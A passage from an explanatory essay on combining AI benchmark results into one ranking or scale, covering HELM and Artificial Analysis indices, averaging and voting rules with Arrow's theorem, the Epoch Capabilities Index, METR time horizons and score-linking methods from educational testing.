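HELM is a set of public leaderboards from Stanford University. Its earlier general leaderboards ranked models by their mean win rate against the other models. In *HELM Capabilities*, Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) replaced this with the mean score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, dialogue and mathematics. Four of the tests already had scores between 0 and 1. The dialogue test, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, so they mapped 1 to 0 and 10 to 1.

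Gemini 2.0 Flash came first of 22 models with 0.679, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, although other models had the best scores on four of the five tests. Xu and colleagues attribute its first place mainly to a high score on the mathematics test, Omni-MATH. Each test has between 448 and 1,000 items, so a lead of 0.005 could easily be luck. HELM still uses this method for the leaderboard, but Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists the software as in maintenance mode since June 2026.

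The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is a weighted average. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of November 2026 combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability). Each benchmark has a weight of 5% to 15%.

Most tests in the Artificial Analysis index produce percentages, but AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces an Elo rating. Elo ratings come from chess, and here they depend on which model's work wins in comparisons between two models. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so 500 becomes 0 and 2,500 becomes 1. It sets lower results to 0 and higher ones to 1. Within that range, a gain of 90 Elo points adds 4.5 percentage points on the test and, at a weight of 15%, about 0.7 points on the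 index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of the same gain. The company also freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, because ratings otherwise drift as new competitors arrive.

A component's influence on the index can differ widely from its official weight. On version 4.3, from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A rough breakdown, based on results published by Artificial Analysis (2026), attributes about two-thirds of that gap to two components with a combined weight of 15%. Astra led by 19 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test with 10% of the weight, which contributed 1.9 points. Its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol, which contributed about 2 points although the measure had only 5% of the weight.

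A new version of a composite benchmark can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. Astra scored 53 on version 4.3, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives it 57 on version 5. Between the two versions, the company dropped four benchmarks that had made up 35% of the weight, replaced another with a harder version and added three new ones.

Rankings can also change between versions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was first and Astra was second, 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.3, released the same month, swapped two benchmarks with 15% of the weight, and Artificial Analysis then reported a tie between Fable 5.1 and Astra at 53.

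Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because models had saturated it. In version 4.2, it also doubled the weight of private test material to 40% to make it harder for developers to train for the test. This second change was meant to make the scores more trustworthy, not to redefine intelligence, but it still affects the ranking. The company had delayed updates to keep the index stable through several model launches, then decided that the index was losing relevance. The index went through nine versions from January to November 2026, so a score without a version number is hard to interpret.

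Even within one version, models with very different strengths can have the same total. In a snapshot by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 had a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A laboratory choosing a scientific assistant would learn more from the science score than from the total.

### Arithmetic or geometric mean

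An arithmetic mean lets strength on one test make up for weakness on another, point for point. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the root, so low scores pull it down more. For models A and B, the choice decides the winner:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 20 | 55 | 42.4 |
| Model B | 80 | 28 | 54 | 47.3 |

The classic argument for the geometric mean comes from tests of computer speed, where it was common to divide each machine's results by those of a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace showed in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986) that the arithmetic mean of these ratios can rank machines differently depending on the reference machine, while the geometric mean gives the same ranking with any reference.

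The same thing happens with A and B. If the reference model scores 30 on both tests, A's ratios are 3 and 0.67 and B's are 2.67 and 0.93, so A leads on the arithmetic mean by 1.83 to 1.80. If the reference model scores 60 and 10, A's ratios are 1.5 and 2 and B's are 1.33 and 2.8, so B leads by 2.07 to 1.75. On the geometric mean, B is about 12% ahead with either reference, because changing the reference multiplies both models' means by the same number.

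The argument applies when the scores are ratios to an arbitrary baseline. It is less convincing for accuracy, which has a fixed scale from 0% to 100%. With geometric means, the winner can also depend on whether one counts correct answers or errors. A's error rates are 10% and 80%, and B's are 20% and 72%. The geometric means are 28.3% for A and 37.9% for B, so A does better on errors, although B had the higher geometric mean accuracy. With arithmetic means, the winner is the same either way.

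Very low scores also distort the geometric mean. A rise from 1% to 2% on a hard test increases the mean as much as a rise from 45% to 90% on another test, because each doubles one factor in the product. A single score of zero makes the mean zero.

James Smith, a computer engineer, objected in 1988 that the geometric mean of running times does not track the total time a user waits. A similar objection applies to AI models. If half of a user's tasks resemble test 1 and half resemble test 2, A will complete about 55 in every 100 and B about 54. The arithmetic mean, with weights that match the mix of tasks, predicts the number of tasks completed, so it suits someone who cares only about that number.

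The geometric mean makes more sense when a user needs both abilities at once. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Safety Index that covers both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would score 100 on the first and 0 on the second. Its arithmetic mean would be 50, the same as a model that scores 50 on both, but its geometric mean would be 0. Index makers can also set a strict limit when scoring single tasks. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows, Artificial Analysis gives a task zero if the model breaks any of its guardrails, however many objectives it completes.

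### Averaging rankings

Rankings avoid the problem of units altogether. The oldest such method is the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. With four models, first place on a test is worth 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place 0. Suppose two tests rank the models A, B, C, D and a third ranks them B, C, D, A:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
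| Model A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Model D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B wins by 7 points to 6. If C and D are removed, A wins by 2 points to 1 because it beats B on two of the three tests, even though nothing about A or B has changed.

Mean win rate also depends on the set of models, because it is a Borda count divided by the maximum possible points. B's 7 points out of 9 become a mean win rate of 0.78, and A's 6 points become 0.67. Xu and colleagues gave this dependence as one of two reasons for abandoning mean win rate. The other was that tiny differences in score can reverse ranks. A win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 30, so noise on a saturated test can move a model several places. The aggregate reference ranking in BenchBench also uses mean win rates, so it carries both risks.

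The Borda count has some merit here. On test 3, C and D finished between B and A, which hints that B won by a wide margin, while no model separated A from B on the other two tests. But the number of models in between is only a rough measure of the margin, because their scores are unevenly spaced, and a developer could increase that number by entering several near-copies of one model.

Kemeny's rule, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, instead picks the overall order that contradicts the tests on the fewest pairs of models. In the example, that order is A, B, C, D. It contradicts only test 3, on three pairs, and A stays ahead of B when C and D are removed. Exact solutions become very hard to find for long lists, since even ten models have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

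Under Kemeny's rule, the order of two models can depend on a third when the test results form a cycle. Suppose three tests rank three models A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. A beats B on two tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Kemeny's rule finds three equally good orders, including A, B, C. If the index maker publishes that order and B is later withdrawn, C moves ahead of A because it beats A on two of the three tests.

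### Arrow's theorem and the cost of variety

No cleverer rule can remove this problem entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof about voting that carries over to benchmarks if the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. With three or more models, no method of turning the tests' rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of rankings that the tests might produce.
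- If every test ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests order those two.
- No single test always determines the result.

The Borda count and Kemeny's rule both break the third condition. A field that settles on one standard benchmark breaks the fourth.

Real benchmarks may not need the first condition of Arrow's theorem, which is that the rule must handle every possible set of rankings, including those that produce cycles. Tests that mostly reflect general capability will rank models in much the same way, so nearly any rule will give a stable answer. Stable answers are harder to get when the tests disagree, which is also when a user most wants help combining them.

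Zhang and Hardt (2024) tested this link in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They measured a benchmark's diversity by how much its tasks disagree about the ranking of models, and its sensitivity by how much the overall ranking moves after changes that should be irrelevant. For benchmarks that combine rankings, one such change is adding other models to the comparison. Across eleven benchmarks that combine rankings and seven that combine scores, those with more diverse tasks were more sensitive. They also found that the overall rankings of existing benchmarks were highly unstable under these changes.

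If every task ranks models in the same order, adding a model cannot change how the others rank, so one end of the trade-off between task diversity and ranking stability holds by logic. Benchmarks in actual use follow the same pattern, with less stable rankings where tasks disagree more. An index maker who adds an unusual test to cover more of a construct should therefore expect a less stable ranking, and should check how much it changes when models are added or removed.

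### Does using scores avoid the problem?

Arrow's proof applies only to methods that use just the order of the models. Scores also show the size of the gaps between them. When scores on fixed scales are averaged, whether model A finishes ahead of model B depends only on their own results, and all four conditions hold in their usual sense. This is a good argument for HELM's change of method. Min-max normalisation does not have this advantage if the minimum and maximum are taken from the models being compared.

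Taking the arithmetic mean of scores assumes that a point is worth the same on every test. If model A leads model B by 10 points on test 1 and trails by 8 on test 2, the mean puts A first. But going from 20 to 28 on a hard test may take far more ability than going from 80 to 90 on an easy one, and the scores alone cannot show whether it does. Zhang and Hardt also found the same trade-off in the seven benchmarks that combine scores, so using scores does not protect an index against every irrelevant change.

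A company that knows its own tasks can sometimes use the cost of each kind of failure to work out how many points on one benchmark should make up for a point lost on another. The publisher of a general index has to choose one rate for thousands of users with different costs. For some safety properties, critics argue that no rate is acceptable, because good results on one test cannot make up for dangerous results on another.

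## Placing benchmarks on one common scale

An average works best when every model has a score on every test and a point means the same on all of them. AI benchmarks rarely meet either condition. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and older models would fail almost completely on the harder tests that replace those benchmarks. An early model and a recent one may therefore have no test on which both get an informative score.

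*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them. If some models took both an old test and a newer one, their results show how much harder the newer test is, so models that took only one of the two can be compared. The paper comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI uses the approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

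### Joining tests that share a few models

The method gives each AI model one number, its ability, and each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. More capable models approach 100% and weaker ones approach 0%, along an S-shaped curve called a logistic function. The curve has a shallow slope when a benchmark has a wide mix of easy and hard items, because weak models can solve some items and strong models still miss some.

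In an example with three models and two tests, both tests have a slope of 1 and the difficulty of test 1 is set to 0. Model A scores 50% on test 1, so its ability is also 0. Model B scores 73% on test 1, the expected score for an ability 1 above the difficulty, so its ability is 1. B scores 27% on test 2, the expected score for an ability 1 below the difficulty, so test 2 has a difficulty of 2. Model C scores 50% on test 2, so its ability is also 2.

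| | Ability | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 50% | (12%) |
| Model B | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | 2 | (88%) | 50% |

A and C never took the same test, yet the scale puts C two units above A. The numbers in brackets are the scale's predictions of the missing scores, which anyone could check by running those tests.

The example treats the slope of test 2 as known. The same scores would put C at 1.5 with a slope of 2, and at 3 with a slope of 0.5. C stays ahead of B either way, but its lead changes a lot. Estimating the slope requires at least one more shared model with a different ability.

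Relying on one shared model is also risky because its unusual strengths or weaknesses can distort the other models' estimates. If B were unusually good at the material in test 2 and scored 38%, the test would look easier and C's estimated ability would fall to about 1.5, even though C's answers were the same. Ho and colleagues therefore leave out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

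The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit by convention, giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

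They estimate everything else by least squares. A program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty discourages extreme estimates. The data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark combinations are missing. They have about five scores for each of the 253 numbers they estimate.

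On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. Such numbers mean little alone, so Ho and colleagues suggest comparing them with a familiar gap. By that measure, OpenAI's o1-mini (2.16) is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4.

### How well the scale predicts

This procedure produces ability estimates whether or not the tests have anything in common, so its predictions need checking. Ho and colleagues split the scores into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine (ten-fold cross-validation). The predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in the hidden scores and were typically off by about 10 percentage points.

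Some of that success is easy, since knowing which benchmarks are hard is enough to predict low scores on them. Within single benchmarks, the curve explained an average of 71% of the variation for those with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. Both figures are probably slightly high, because the curve was fitted using the same scores.

Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, in place of the S-shaped curve. It predicted hidden scores equally well (87%). The data therefore don't show which curve is right, although the choice of curve affects how far apart the models end up. A forum post, *General capability*, makes the related objection that talking about the speed of progress requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of capability, which benchmark scores don't provide.

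Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This follows from the logistic curve, on which equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. A different definition of an equal step could stretch one part of the scale without changing the order of the models. The assumed curve therefore matters more to a claim that progress has doubled in speed than to a claim that one model is ahead of another.

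The choice of benchmarks seems to matter less for the overall trend. Ho and colleagues estimated that the abilities of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. When they repeated the calculation 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, the rate mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64.

They also looked for signs that developers train for particular tests or report only flattering results. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report than on those they don't. Randomly dividing the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so the gap is not good evidence of either practice. But the comparison used only 19 benchmarks and could have missed a real effect.

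Estimates for the newest and hardest tests are less certain. When every model scores close to zero, the results show that a test is hard but barely show how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overstates the difficulty of these tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI now draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs some tests itself, takes other scores from public leaderboards, and uses developers' own reports for older benchmarks such as MMLU. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

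Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*).

An eight-point lead produces a larger score gap on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and ARC-AGI's slope, a model rated 166 should score 30% and one rated 174 should score 70%. With WeirdML's slope, the expected scores are 42% and 58%.

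A benchmark is most informative about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. With ARC-AGI's slope, one extra ECI point raises the expected score by about 5 percentage points when a model scores 50%, but by only about 1 when it scores 95%. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off for test makers. A thousand questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences within a narrow range of ability. Spreading the questions across more difficulty levels covers a wider range, but leaves few at each level and makes the results noisier. A saturated test therefore has little effect on the ECI values of the best models, even if it stays in the index. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, has to remove such tests from its weighted average or reduce their weights by hand.

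Before fitting the scale, Epoch AI adjusts the scores for guessing and for known faults. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a score of 25% becomes 0. About 40% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics, were faulty, so a score of 60% counts as full marks. If a model has results from several settings, Epoch AI uses the highest score on each benchmark. This is meant to capture the upper end of what a model can do, but it also favours models that evaluators have tested in more settings.

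Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method for the main index instead of least squares. The method starts with a wide range of possible abilities, difficulties and slopes and works out which combinations are plausible given the scores. It estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark and assumes that noise shrinks as expected scores approach 0% or 100%. A model's published value is the average of its plausible abilities, with an interval that contains 90% of them.

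Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives two reasons for the change: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models. To compare models X and Y, one can count how often X has the higher ability among the plausible combinations of parameter values. This is more informative than checking whether their uncertainty intervals overlap, because errors in the estimated difficulties of shared benchmarks can shift both models' ability estimates in the same direction.

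The intervals don't account for uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, leaked questions, or errors common to many of the tests. They also describe each model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose values are fixed and so have no uncertainty. Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, new results can shift a model's value even when nobody has retested it. A quoted ECI value should therefore include its date.

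The scale is mainly useful for tracking progress over periods longer than the useful life of one benchmark. Ho and colleagues tested whether it could also detect a sudden acceleration. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. On real results, it showed the pace of progress increasing by a factor of 1.95 in about April 2024. Because false alarms are so common, such a finding is a reason to investigate but needs support from other evidence.

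They also combined abilities with data on the computation used in training. Their central estimate was that the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of six each year. But the estimates ranged from no reduction to a factor of 50, mainly because it is unclear how much extra computation improves ability.

Two scales built by the same method may not be comparable. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. Too few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on Anthropic's scale cannot be compared directly with scores on Epoch AI's.

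### Working with individual items

The Rosetta Stone method treats each benchmark as a single question scored as a percentage. Item response theory applies the same logistic curve to individual items. To merge two tests with it, a researcher pools their items and fits them together. The two sets of difficulties share one scale because some models answered items from both tests.

Item-level results help evaluators compare models that have taken different parts of a test. Suppose one evaluator runs only the 100 easiest questions on model A, another runs only the 100 hardest on model B, and both models score 60%. Evaluators who know how difficult each question is can tell that B is the stronger model. They can also use item-level results to choose short tests suited to each model and to find faulty questions, such as those that strong models get wrong more often than weak ones.

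Many benchmarks have no published item-level results, so Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score instead, such as a single score for MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions. This let them cover more benchmarks and a wider range of difficulty than earlier work that applied item response theory to language models.

Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, also start from individual items but use only how the models rank on each one. They pool items from many benchmarks. A user can search the pool for a topic such as immunology, and the system ranks the models on the relevant items it finds. Using only rankings lets the system combine items with different kinds of results, such as right or wrong answers, numerical scores and human preferences between two answers.

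ONEBench uses the Plackett-Luce model to combine these small rankings into a large one. Every AI model has a strength, and its chance of coming first on an item is its strength divided by the total strength of the models compared. The same rule applies to second place among the remaining models. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the chance of the order A, B, C is 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38%. ONEBench looks for the strengths that make the observed rankings most likely. An item that ranks only A and B still helps, because their relative chances are the same whether or not C is included.

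Ghosh and colleagues compared ONEBench's rankings with the average-score rankings of four established leaderboards and found high correlations. They say that the method stays reliable with over 95% of the measurements missing, which would cut the cost of testing by up to 20 times. However, they also call averaging suboptimal and want to replace it, so the correlations show that ONEBench can recover a leaderboard's order from few measurements but are weaker evidence that the order is right. Gaps in published results may also follow a pattern that is harder to correct for, such as when developers leave out their models' worst scores.

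Unlike the voting rules discussed earlier, ONEBench rests mainly on Ghosh and colleagues' assumption that an underlying ranking exists and that each item gives a noisy view of it. Arrow's theorem is about combining genuine disagreements. The assumption is reasonable for items that test one ability, but a mixture of poetry and accounting items may have no single ranking to recover. The Plackett-Luce model can also rank A below B even when A does better on most of the items they share.

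### Human time as the unit

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, measures the difficulty of a task in a unit from outside the tests, the time a skilled human needs to complete it. On METR's scale, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours.

Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using three suites of tasks. HCAST contains software tasks that take people from minutes to many hours, RE-Bench contains AI research problems that take about eight hours, and the third suite contains small software tasks that take seconds. The suites can share a scale if every task has a human completion time, whatever its format. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a later collection of about 230 tasks in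 about 80 families. Each model typically attempts every task eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.

METR then fits a logistic curve for each model, which relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the time humans take on a task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the chance falls as tasks get longer. If a model's 50% horizon is two hours and each halving of task length doubles its odds of success, its odds are 1 to 1 at two hours, 2 to 1 at one hour and 4 to 1 at 30 minutes. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

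Because the difficulties are based on human performance, they don't shift when new models join the comparison, and someone could add a suite that no earlier model had taken. The ECI cannot add such a suite. Epoch AI points out that the ECI's difficulties reflect how hard tasks are for AI models on average rather than for humans. A time horizon is also easier to explain to an outsider than an index value of 174.

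One drawback of METR's method is that somebody has to time skilled people on long tasks. Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty for a machine, since a model may easily finish a long but routine job and fail at a short one that requires careful reading of a diagram. METR's tasks are mainly about software, so its horizons apply directly to a narrower range of work than the ECI covers.

The ability scale nevertheless agrees fairly well with METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their ability estimates and the logarithm of the horizons, using about 60% of the models that had both, and kept the rest for checking. The abilities accounted for 85% of the variation in the horizons. Scores on single benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%, across the 18 benchmarks that had enough models in common with METR. On the fitted line, GPT-5's ability of 2.65 corresponds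 to a horizon of about three hours, and a year's progress of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6.

Epoch AI did not use METR's results in the ECI at launch, as a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* confirms. It now uses them, so agreement between the current ECI and METR's horizons is no longer independent evidence for either.

A scale in hours can also run out of long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, and it had by then estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is outside the range of the data, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve. A technical correction to METR's fitting method lowered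 the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR can fix the shortage only by adding longer tasks, and timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive.

### When one benchmark becomes two

Ho and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in fitting whole benchmarks. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, each half counts as a full benchmark, so together they get about twice the weight of the original.

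If a model scores 73% on a coding test and 50% on a maths test, both with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, the coding result implies an ability of 1 and the maths result an ability of 0. Least squares, without the small penalty, gives an estimate of 0.47. If the makers of the coding test then publish its halves as separate benchmarks and the model scores 73% on each, the estimate rises to 0.63, although the model has answered no new questions.

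Something similar could happen in the ECI, which includes both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and counts FrontierMath's Tier 4 separately from its first three tiers. Epoch AI limits the problem in one case, by counting only the corrected version of a FrontierMath test when a model has taken both the old and corrected versions. The Bayesian method doesn't solve the problem in general, because it treats each score as separate evidence about a model's ability. Splitting a test would therefore also make the model's interval too narrow.

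Ho and colleagues see item-level data as the most promising remedy, because splitting the same questions into two files would then not affect the scale. But pooling items gives longer tests more influence. MMLU's 16,000 questions could outweigh a few dozen hard mathematics problems, at least for models for which neither set is trivial or impossible. Whoever builds the scale must therefore decide how much weight to give each subject, and Ho and colleagues' method lets users set these weights.

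The results with randomly dropped benchmarks suggest that uneven weights don't greatly distort the estimated pace of progress. They are less reassuring for someone choosing between two models with similar scores, since a few extra coding tests could decide which ranks higher.

### What a single ability leaves out

A single ability score, like the total in a composite index, can hide a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found examples by looking at where their predictions failed. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted from its ability, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its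 field.

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that for the first two, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index, then re-estimates each model's ability using only the tests in that domain. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

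These indices are good for comparing models within a domain, but they rest on fewer results. A model needs results on only two benchmarks in a domain to get a value. The indices also can't show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at software engineering, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

The general ECI contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 benchmarks and fitted a new joint scale before calculating the Cyber ECI. Mantell and Stewart report that on this measure, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) performs about as well as the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier. The general ECI could not have shown this, because a model can lag by a different amount in each field.

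A common scale can help with safety questions that are about capability. For example, a cybersecurity index can track the skill that largely determines whether a model could break into a computer network. But a model with a high ECI may or may not treat applicants fairly or decline to help with an attack.

Adding bias or refusal tests to the ECI would not fix this. Epoch AI's Bayesian method allows only positive slopes, so it assumes that more capable models score higher on every benchmark. If more capable models did worse on a safety test, the best fit would be a nearly flat curve, and the test would have almost no influence on the index. If they did better, the index would again reward models for general capability.

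An evaluator can instead build a separate scale from safety tests alone, as some researchers have done with item response theory. But if the tests measure unrelated things, a single ability score per model can mislead. A model that passes a quiz about stereotypes but fails a test of loan advice may get the same score as a model with the opposite results, although a bank would have good reason to prefer the one that passed the loan advice test.

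## Converting scores from one test to another

A conversion table lists which score on one test corresponds to each score on another. Unlike a common scale, it keeps the original scores. Applicants to American universities can take either the SAT or the ACT, and researchers have produced several tables for converting between them since the early 1990s. With a similar table for two reasoning benchmarks, a buyer could compare a model tested on only one with a model tested on only the other, without changes to either benchmark.

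*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes early proposals for tables that convert scores between the SAT and ACT, as a way to avoid excessive testing in schools. The testing specialists Angoff and Lindquist opposed the idea in the 1960s, partly because people might misuse the tables. The calculation produces a converted score for any two tests, but what people can conclude from that score depends on how much the tests have in common.

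### Grades of linking

Mislevy, in *Linking Educational Assessments* (1992), and Linn, in *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments* (1993), tried to organise the terms for different kinds of link. Holland and Dorans revised the scheme in 2006. The table below combines the older and newer terms, ordered from the strongest link to the weakest.

| Link | What the tests must share | What a converted score is good for |
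|---|---|---|
| Equating | Blueprint, reliability, testing conditions and purpose | Replacing the other score for any use |
| Calibration | Subject matter, but not length, difficulty or reliability | Comparison on one scale, with a different margin of error for each test |
| Concordance | Similar content, use, length and reliability | Comparing test-takers like those used to build the table |
| Projection | A group that took both tests | Predicting the other score for similar test-takers |
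| Moderation | Very little, since both the tests and the test-takers may differ | Very general comparisons |

Equating converts scores between alternate forms of a single test, such as SAT papers from two different dates. Holland and Dorans set six requirements for it. Both forms must measure the same construct, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability. It should not matter to a test-taker of any ability which form they get. The conversion table should be the same whichever group of test-takers it is based on, and it should pair the same scores in both directions. Moses treats these as goals that real tests rarely meet perfectly. Among AI benchmarks, the nearest equivalent would be two sets of problems generated from the same templates and run with the same software.

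Calibration covers cases such as a short screening version of a long test. A 100-question subset of a benchmark can share a scale with the full version, but its scores will be noisier. Moses avoids the term "calibration" because people also use it for other things, including fitting item response models.

The tables that convert scores between the SAT and the ACT are concordances. In one version of the comparison, mathematics made up half of the SAT total but only a quarter of the ACT total, and the table came out differently for men and women and for different ethnic groups. A table linking two reasoning benchmarks with different shares of algebra and logic puzzles would likewise come out differently for models that are unusually good at algebra.

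Projection predicts a model's score on one test from its score on another, but converting the predicted score back doesn't return the original score. Suppose two tests both have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and correlate at 0.6. A model that scores 70 on the first is 20 points above average, so its predicted score on the second is 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 62. But a model that scores 62 on the second is predicted to score only about 57 on the first. A concordance would pair 70 with 70 in both directions, so it looks more like a unit conversion, but its predictions are less accurate.

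Moderation can match score distributions or rely on expert judgement. For example, an evaluator matches distributions by labelling the top tenth of models on each of two leaderboards "advanced", even though the leaderboards list different models.

### A worked conversion

Suppose five models have taken two invented reasoning benchmarks, X and Y:

| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 22 |
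| Model B | 55 | 30 |
| Model C | 65 | 45 |
| Model D | 75 | 41 |
| Model E | 85 | 60 |

Equipercentile conversion pairs scores that have the same percentile rank within the group. The lowest score on X, 45, converts to the lowest on Y, 22. The second-highest scores are 75 and 45, so 75 on X converts to 45 on Y, although model D, which scored 75 on X, scored 41 on Y. Interpolation converts scores that fall between these pairs, so 70 on X converts to 43 on Y.

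Five other models, F to J, come from a developer that trained them on material resembling test Y. They have the same five scores on X as the first group, but score 35, 48, 52, 66 and 75 on Y. The conversion table now depends on which models the evaluator uses to build it:

| Score on X | Converted using A to E | Converted using F to J | Converted using all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 22 | 35 | 26 |
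| 55 | 30 | 48 | 38 |
| 65 | 41 | 52 | 46.5 |
| 75 | 45 | 66 | 56 |
| 85 | 60 | 75 | 70.5 |

A score of 75 on X converts to 45 on Y using the first group's table, 66 using the second group's, and 56 using the table for all the models pooled. Pooling doesn't solve the problem, because the pooled figure is 11 points above the first group's and 10 below the second's. Dorans and Holland proposed measuring this dependence on the group by dividing the typical gap between the group tables and the pooled one by the standard deviation of the scores on Y. Here the gap is about 8 points, or half a standard deviation.

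The correlation between two tests is a common check on whether to publish a conversion table. Dorans argued for a minimum of 0.866, the point at which knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. The correlations between X and Y within the two groups are 0.94 and 0.99, both above this minimum. But the correlation within a group doesn't change if every model in it scores higher on one test by the same amount. Across all ten models the correlation drops to 0.84, which an evaluator who had only models A to E would not see.

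The same weakness has appeared in real tests. Moses describes an analysis, published in 2021, in which he and Dorans linked tests through school districts' average scores. Although the averages correlated at 0.98 or more, the links differed from state to state.

### Uncommon Measures

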